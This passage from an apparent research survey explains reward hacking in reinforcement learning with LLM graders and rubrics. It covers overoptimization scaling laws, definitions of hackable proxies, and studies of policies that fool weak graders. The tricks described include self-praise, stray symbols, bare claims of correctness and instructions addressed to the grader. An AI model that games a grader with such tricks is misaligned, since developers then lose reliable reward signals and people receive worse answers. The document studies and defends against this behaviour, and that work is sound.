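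LLM graders produced all these figures. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B judged grounding and coverage using the same main prompt as in training, so those two columns probably contain the same errors as the reward. The creative-writing column is more independent because GPT-4.1 judged it and training did not target it, though GPT-4.1 may prefer fuller responses. The study reports no uncertainty estimates. The grounding averages come from 1,024 answers, which implies a sampling error of up to about 1.5 points. The 1.5-point gap between the two combined rewards may therefore be due to chance.

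One of the four benchmarks in the coverage averages asks for biographies without a source document, and coverage there fell from about 39% before training to 4–5% under every reward. Without that benchmark, average coverage was 48% before training, 43% with grounding alone, 55% with the generic proxy, 65% with the three-part reward and 71% with coverage alone. The rubrics still lead, but the generic proxy looks more useful than the paper suggests.

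The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Rewarding only grounding or only coverage again reduced the other. But with an equal mixture of the two rewards, about 50% of answers were fully grounded, as many as with the grounding reward alone, and coverage rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests that the trade-off is less fixed than the Qwen results imply. The DeepSeek grounding scores for three of the rewards should be treated with caution, because they differ between the main results and the detailed breakdown.

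### Where the substitute kept up, and where it didn't

A strong grader roughly matched an exact check when the check worked properly. Graders clearly outperformed exact checks only when the checks failed on complex answers. The grader was probably closer to the true objective there, because the task reward was rejecting correct answers. Adding rubrics to a sound answer key raised scores by only a point or two and required more computation.

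Graders fell short when they were too weak for the material, as with the small checker on complex answers. Rubric rewards also fell short when the rubric left out something important. The coverage rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness* worked as intended, but they gave no reward for supporting a claim. Adding a grounding term fixed this, which a better grader would not have done.

The successful graders had information or ability that the policy lacked. In mathematics, the grader had an answer key or was a much larger model than the policy. In medicine, it had a reference answer or a rubric based on one. A grader scoring SEAL's self-edits would have no information about which facts the policy still lacks, so good results in mathematics and medicine are weak evidence that a rubric would work as well for SEAL.

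## Why optimising an approximate score can miss the true objective

A grader's score carries some information about how good an output is, along with some error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split it into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the output serves the true objective. Bias is error that depends on features of the output, such as extra marks for self-praise. Noise is random error, which a policy can't learn to exploit.

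### Random noise makes selection less effective

Suppose an unbiased grader's score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The score then has twice the variance of quality, and its correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a program samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If it could pick the best of 16 by true quality, the winner would be 1.77 standard deviations better than the average output. If it picks by the grader's score, the gain is 1.25. The winner's score is about 2.50 above average, but half of that is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, with quality and score both measured from their averages:

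expected quality = score × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

More samples can make up the difference. The best of 100 outputs by the grader's score is again 1.77 standard deviations better than average, as good as the best of 16 by true quality. Ignoring the cost of generating the outputs, the grader is cheaper if one grading costs less than about a sixth of one task measurement. With a worse grader, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, matching the best of 16 would take nearly 3,000 outputs.

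A developer could instead grade each output several times. If the grader's errors differ from call to call, averaging four grades per output cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Picking the best of 16 outputs then gains 1.58 and uses 64 gradings. Grading 64 different outputs once each gains 1.66, but the policy must generate 48 more outputs.

Selecting from more outputs also moves the results further from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measure this drift as KL divergence, which for best-of-n they calculate as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.84 for 16 outputs and 3.62 for 100. In this example the extra drift does no harm, because quality keeps rising with n.

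Whether optimising an approximate score improves true quality depends on how the score's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves results for two cases. If the errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, the best policy under a KL penalty still improves true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, a policy can earn a very high score with almost no gain in quality, even with the penalty. The errors in a rubric score between 0 and 1 are bounded, but they may still depend on what the output contains.

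### A bias that selection can find

Now suppose that 1% of outputs contain a trick, such as a confident statement that the answer meets every criterion. The grader adds ten points to these outputs, which puts them ahead of almost every ordinary output, even though they are one standard deviation worse in quality.

| Outputs sampled | Picked by true quality | Picked by a noisy score | Picked by a noisy score with the trick |
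|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 2.03 | −0.85 |

The chance that a sample includes the trick is 15% for 16 outputs, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. The average gain therefore peaks at about 15 outputs and then falls, although the winner's score keeps rising. Averaging repeated grades doesn't help, because the trick earns the same bonus each time.

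The trick is also easy to miss in advance. A developer who compared the grader with experts on 50 outputs would have a 60% chance of seeing no examples of it, and would probably conclude that the grader was useful.

Best-of-n leaves the trick in 1% of outputs, but GRPO makes it more common by reinforcing rollouts that contain it. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

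How soon the true reward falls depends on which outputs the grader overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes an exact calculation for a model with five possible outputs. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. Under selection on the proxy, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. In another version, the proxy overrates an output that the model already produces often, and the true reward falls from the start, although the proxy's largest error is 0.9 in both versions. An early rise in true reward is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to optimise for longer.

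### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ever ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. That is, there are policies A and B for which:

proxy(A) > proxy(B), but true reward(A) < true reward(B)

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot always makes the same choices, because the missing room is worth no more than either of the others. By the same reasoning, a rubric can safely omit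 details only if all of them together matter no more than the least important criterion it includes.

The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.6 points on average from both the proxy and the owner. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It earns less from the proxy, 0.5 points, but more from the owner, 1.5 points.

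Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with finitely many states and actions. Across the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result also holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

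Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so almost any rubric narrower than the true objective will be hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't rule out behaviour that conflicts with people's broader values. They suggest limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before deployment.

This standard is demanding, as they acknowledge, because it counts every reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never reach. The grader with random noise and no bias is hackable by this definition because it ranks some outputs wrongly, yet selecting on its scores always improved average quality in the example.

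*Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy on the true reward. The grader with the trick meets this definition too. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.54 with quality across all outputs, but unlimited selection leaves only trick outputs.

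### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO.

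The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

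Independent normal noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because the gold score should then keep rising with the proxy score. The team mainly attributes the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores, and more training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked after about the same amount of drift. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Their curves also don't measure any difference between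 the gold model's judgement and what people want.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later found similar declines in a wide range of environments and reward functions. In its geometric explanation, changes that raise the proxy can also raise the true reward until the policy reaches a limit on what it can do. Raising the proxy further may then require changes that lower the true reward.

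*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than its exact shape. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that retraining the proxy on new human feedback slows the decline, though each round helps less.

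Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true quality is normally distributed and independent across responses, and nobody knows the qualities when choosing which pairs to compare. The gain is then at most:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

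Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-16, K is 1.84, which limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations. Selecting by true quality achieves a gain of 1.77.

The limit set by the data rises so slowly that doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, more drift can't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the proxy's errors.

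Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but curves that rose with M or its square root fitted much worse. The team selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and used no human labels. The rule also applies less directly to rubric rewards, because a developer can use an off-the-shelf grader without training it on comparisons.

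### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, studied the same problem for rubrics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor that multiplies an output's probability is 2.7 times as large for a score of 1 as for a score of 0.9, and 148 times as large as for a score of 0.5. The highest scores therefore have by far the most influence on the new policy.

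If score = quality + bias, the multiplier is exp(quality / β) × exp(bias / β), so weakening the penalty amplifies the bias along with the quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar extra factor for rewards with a spurious part. The formula describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

To isolate the effect of errors at different points on the scale, Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions. The base policy's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality, so an output with a quality of 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The proxy may reorder these outputs but gives out the same spread of scores, and outputs of equal quality always get equal scores. The drift then depends only on β, whatever mistakes the proxy makes, and the new policy's average quality is:

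average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u / β) du / [β(exp(1 / β) − 1)]

Here q(u) is the true quality of outputs with proxy score u. The table applies this formula to a correct proxy and to proxies that reverse the order of one half of the outputs.

| β | Correct proxy | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
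| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the top half produces the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. As the penalty weakens, average quality rises to about 0.63 and then drops towards 0.5. Reversing the bottom half hardly matters, even though it causes just as many ranking errors.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly. In their calculations, a proxy that got only the top 10% right came close to the optimum at a moderate amount of drift. This requires misgraded outputs to stay out of the top 10%, so a grader that ranked every excellent answer correctly but gave the highest score to a trick would still fail. Their model also leaves out random noise and any bias that affects only some outputs of a given quality.

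### Refining a rubric with excellent answers

An ordinary rubric may be weakest where accuracy matters most, because excellent answers often meet all the obvious criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues use stronger models to supply such answers, then improve each prompt's rubric in a loop:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. A grader scores a pool of answers from stronger models with the current rubric.
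3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to capture the differences between them.
4. The program repeats the scoring and comparison with the new rubric.

One medical prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric added criteria for urgent imaging, worth 2 points, and for mentioning other nerves that the clot might affect, worth 1. Only one answer met them, and it scored 25 out of 27 while the other scored 22.

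The team tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and 5,000 prompts for medicine and 1,147 for finance. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The team also used two benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, HealthBench and PRBench-Finance. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models.

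| Rubric used in training | Medical wins | HealthBench | Finance wins | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 10.8% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 28.4% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 29.6% |
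| Revised with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

Using better pairs, and more of them, produced better policies on all four measures. The win rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the rubrics. On the expert benchmarks, which are more independent, the revisions added about 5 points in medicine and 3 in finance.

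The revised rubrics also contained knowledge from stronger models, but imitation transferred that knowledge less effectively. Fine-tuning the policy on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a medical win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of about 30%. Training it with a reward model based on preferences between its own responses gave 26.8% and 30.4%, slightly better than training with the first rubric. The gains over the preference model therefore came from revising the rubric with great answers, not from using a rubric in itself.

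A further test partly supports the theory. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better, counting ties as errors. Revising the first rubric with four great pairs raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2% on responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on responses from the weaker base model. Accuracy on the stronger responses can't be the whole explanation, though, because revision with the diverse pairs produced the best policy despite slightly lower agreement on those responses, at 47.9%.

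Revising the rubric also delayed over-optimisation but didn't prevent it. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubric, or with one revised only once, peaked early and declined quickly on the win rate and the expert benchmarks. When the rubric was revised with four great, diverse pairs, the decline began late in training.

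## How trained models exploit graders and rubrics

A policy can receive undeserved reward in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the output does not meet, or the output may meet the criteria of a rubric that omits something important.

Suppose an answer to the earlier bicarbonate question recommends a partial first dose but never explains why. If the grader credits the criterion that asks for the explanation, it has made an error that a better grader could avoid. Another answer might meet all seven criteria but also give a wrong dose for a second drug. No criterion covers that drug, so even a perfect grader would give the answer full marks.

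### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the same medical and science prompts as the RGSD experiments. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader, and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong grader. Three reference graders that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policies' answers with the same rubrics.

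On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the reference graders on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

With the weak grader, the training score rose throughout, but the reference score rose only at first. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the training and reference scores rose together.

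The team also looked at what the policy had just learned. At each checkpoint, 25 steps apart, they took the criteria that the training grader credited for the first time since the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference graders rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three / weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

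The exploitation rate can also rise because real improvement slows down. If random grading errors produce 30 false credits between consecutive checkpoints, and deserved new credits fall from 47 to 16, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even if the policy learns no new way to fool the grader. The stronger evidence of reward hacking is that the training score kept rising while the reference score fell.

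HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its rubrics and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

Larger policies exploited the weak grader no less often. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the reference scores were higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

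### Three recurring errors

Across the four main runs, the training graders gave 53,447 credits that all three reference graders rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate them:

- **Half-met criteria** (36%). One criterion asks for the steps of the calculation and the adjusted dose, and the grader credits an answer that gives only the dose.
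- **Implied content** (35%). The answer recommends a partial dose, and the grader assumes that it has also given the reason.
- **Loose matches** (29%). The criterion asks about the risks of correcting the acidity too fast, and the grader credits a general remark about side effects.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. That mix also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have learned to trigger the same types of error more often instead of finding new ones.

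The most common error occurred even though the grading prompt clearly told the graders to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, except where the criterion merely listed examples.

### Stronger graders and mixed panels

Using a stronger grader cut false credits by about 85% in these experiments and prevented most of the late decline. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini. But the smaller GPT-OSS-20B performed nearly as well, agreeing with the reference graders on 90% of medical and 91% of science criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% and 68%, and nearly all its errors were false credits. Developers therefore need to test a grader rather than judge its accuracy by its size.

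It is unclear how many of the remaining false credits from the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, were errors. The team compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 6,400 judgements of older models' answers, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B and the reference graders all scored about 80 out of 100, so when they disagreed, the experts might well have sided with GPT-OSS-120B.

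Another option is to combine several graders into a panel, in the hope that an answer that fools one won't fool the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, with language models judging solutions without an answer key. The panel's score was smoother than a single grader's, but training collapsed in the same way. The score kept rising while true accuracy fell, which suggests that the policy had found answers that fooled the whole panel.

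*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining reward models reduced but did not eliminate hacking, partly because the models made the same mistakes. In its own experiments, when all the graders shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse to answer, and using a panel of graders did not prevent this. It also found that exploits tied to one answer stayed within the training questions, while those tied to a form of answer spread to new questions. A grader that favours a certain format is therefore a greater concern than one with a wrong fact in a single rubric.

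Developers can also change the training algorithm to make the policy less able to exploit a weak grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter grader replaced the exact check on GSM8K. The policy soon learned to raise its score by filling its answers with meaningless formatting, and its accuracy peaked early. A KL penalty and a penalty on large gradients (the signals that determine each update) each prevented the worst of this exploitation. The gradient penalty gave better final accuracy than the KL penalty, and a weaker grader with the gradient penalty did as well as a stronger grader without it. But the method assumes that small changes to an answer don't sharply change its true quality, which may not hold for reasoning tasks, where one wrong digit can ruin a solution.

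### How soon a policy finds a bias

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang and colleagues, whose division of a score into quality, bias and noise appeared earlier, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary grade + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features are particular words, a fixed layout, good wishes and self-praise. The ordinary grade serves as the measure of true quality, although it comes from a language model (Qwen3.5-27B) that has its own biases.

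The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. They dated the start of the hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

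The start varied from step 68 to step 478, depending largely on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The team measured this tendency with an odds ratio. If a phrase appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
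|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medicine | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that as the policy learns to write good answers, it more often produces features common in them, which gives it more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are few, but the order is nearly perfect, and the pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus. This kind of bias is also the hardest to notice, because answers with the rewarded feature are often good at first.

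Once the policy discovered a bonus, it usually exploited it quickly. The share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed layout. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three. A larger policy would probably find the layout easier and might exploit that bias faster.

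Hacking also reduced the benefit of training. Without an added bias, medical training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and 43.2 with the one for good wishes, and it fell to 36.1 with the one for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, some of the hacked models showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that this benchmark's grader also gives higher scores to some of the same features.

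### Predicting the first weakness a policy will exploit

Wang and colleagues gave their graders known biases and observed when the policy found them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied weaknesses that real graders already had and tried to predict which one the policy would exploit first.

Lyu and colleagues studied seven graders that compared the policy's answers to mathematics problems with the answer key. Some still accepted responses with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols, a bare claim to be correct or an instruction addressed to the grader. The study covered 14 such patterns.

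A policy can learn a pattern only if it produces the pattern and the grader accepts it. The study combines the two conditions in one number, called exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted

Each step had 256 responses. If 4% of them show one pattern and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, about 6.1 responses with that pattern are rewarded per step. If another pattern appears in only 0.3% of responses and the grader accepts it 90% of the time, about 0.7 are rewarded. The policy will therefore probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the grader is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

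The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

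In the main runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than in ordinary data. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The team chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern and either frequency or acceptance rate favoured the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

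A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One grader was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs, because it accepted more of the empty patterns, and exploited the other in only one run. An evaluation that uses only genuine attempts to solve the problem would miss this weakness.

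Exploitation was also limited to hard problems. In GRPO, a rewarded response has a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are rewarded. On hard problems, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of responses at first, and an accepted response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

This suggests a low-compute test that a developer can run before training. The developer collects known exploit patterns, measures how often the grader accepts each one, and samples the policy to see how often it produces them. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples for that last step, equal to about 5% of the responses in one training run.

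Fixing the weakness found this way may not be enough. When the team added a rule rejecting the pattern the policy had exploited, the policy exploited another, and the rule delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly identified the first pattern exploited in three of the four runs with such a rule, but it is of little use for predicting what happens later. In several runs, once the policy had begun to hack, it switched to a pattern with a higher acceptance rate.

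The test covers only patterns that somebody has thought to look for. It also used a small policy and graders that give a single verdict on a short answer. Half-met criteria and loose matches in rubric grading are much harder to count because they don't share a recognisable form.

### Stopping before the decline

Since the true score often rises before it falls, a developer can save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version that a reference grader scores highest. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the weak grader, stopping at the best point would have raised its final HealthBench score from 27.7% to 29.3%. Training with the strong grader raised the score by another 2.7 points.

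Reference grading is affordable if the developer doesn't do it too often. Scoring 300 answers with three reference graders takes 900 calls if each call covers a whole rubric. Repeating this every 25 steps of a 475-step run takes about 17,000 calls, compared with about a million for the training rewards. If a reference call costs 20 times as much as a training call, this adds about a third to the cost of grading. Checking every 100 steps adds less than a tenth.

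Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no grader. Like RGSD, it uses the better answers that a model writes when it can see the rubric. The current policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The program then calculates how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

self-internalisation gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

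A token with a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it contributes about −0.22 to the gap. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that meet the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric. When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet those criteria, even if its training score is still rising.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the reference score (out of 100) for any of the three policy sizes. Stopping when the weak grader's score was highest would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

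The signal could have been misleading if the answers written with the rubric had got worse, since the policy might then have matched them more easily. The team checked those answers in the two weak-grader runs and found that their quality stayed stable. But the gap measures only progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect problems with anything the rubric leaves out. It also doesn't show what the policy is exploiting.

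Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. The agent sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not which part of a score was the bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses what the policy is exploiting, uses code to count how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it became common.

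Across the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent misjudged the step where hacking began by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-layout run, where hacking developed slowly and the agent's estimate was 82 steps late. The same language model in a general coding tool was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from each checkpoint separately, detected no hacking in three of the six runs. Self-praise may look harmless in a single answer, and the problem becomes clear only when most answers contain it.

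This comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six runs contained hacking. The agent read the logs after training had finished, so its accuracy during a run may differ.

A growing gradient may be another sign of reward hacking. The gradient grew when hacking began in the GSM8K experiment with the small grader, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that its size could be misleading if a faulty reward has a broad, flat peak.

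### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric itself by comparing the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong grader. The three reference graders judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the final policy on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't.

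The graders also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training with a stronger grader reduced this loss but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

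The likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, had 90% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content had less than 9%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 52% to 50%, for the second. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

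Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims of every kind. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the "presence" criteria tended to have more false claims, but not a higher proportion of claims that were false. The number matters more than the proportion for a patient who acts on one false claim.

The problem was smaller on HealthBench, where criteria about errors or unwanted content have 22% of the weight and the overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24 points. This is consistent with the imbalance causing the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that it did, because they did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

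The ratings without a rubric are also biased, in this case towards the original model's shorter answers. The graders had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable standard in medicine, but no human readers checked the result. Each training set-up also had only one run.

The comparison is still a useful check, because neither a stronger grader nor early stopping on rubric scores would have revealed the problem. A developer can repeat the comparison by having LLM graders or people judge the trained policy against the original model without seeing the rubric.

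### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every step, so once a policy finds a cheap way to satisfy a general criterion such as "well organised", it can use the trick on every prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose hiding a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step:

1. The grader judges every criterion in one call, as usual.
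2. The program randomly drops a fixed fraction of the criteria, keeping at least three.
3. It calculates the weighted score from the criteria that remain.

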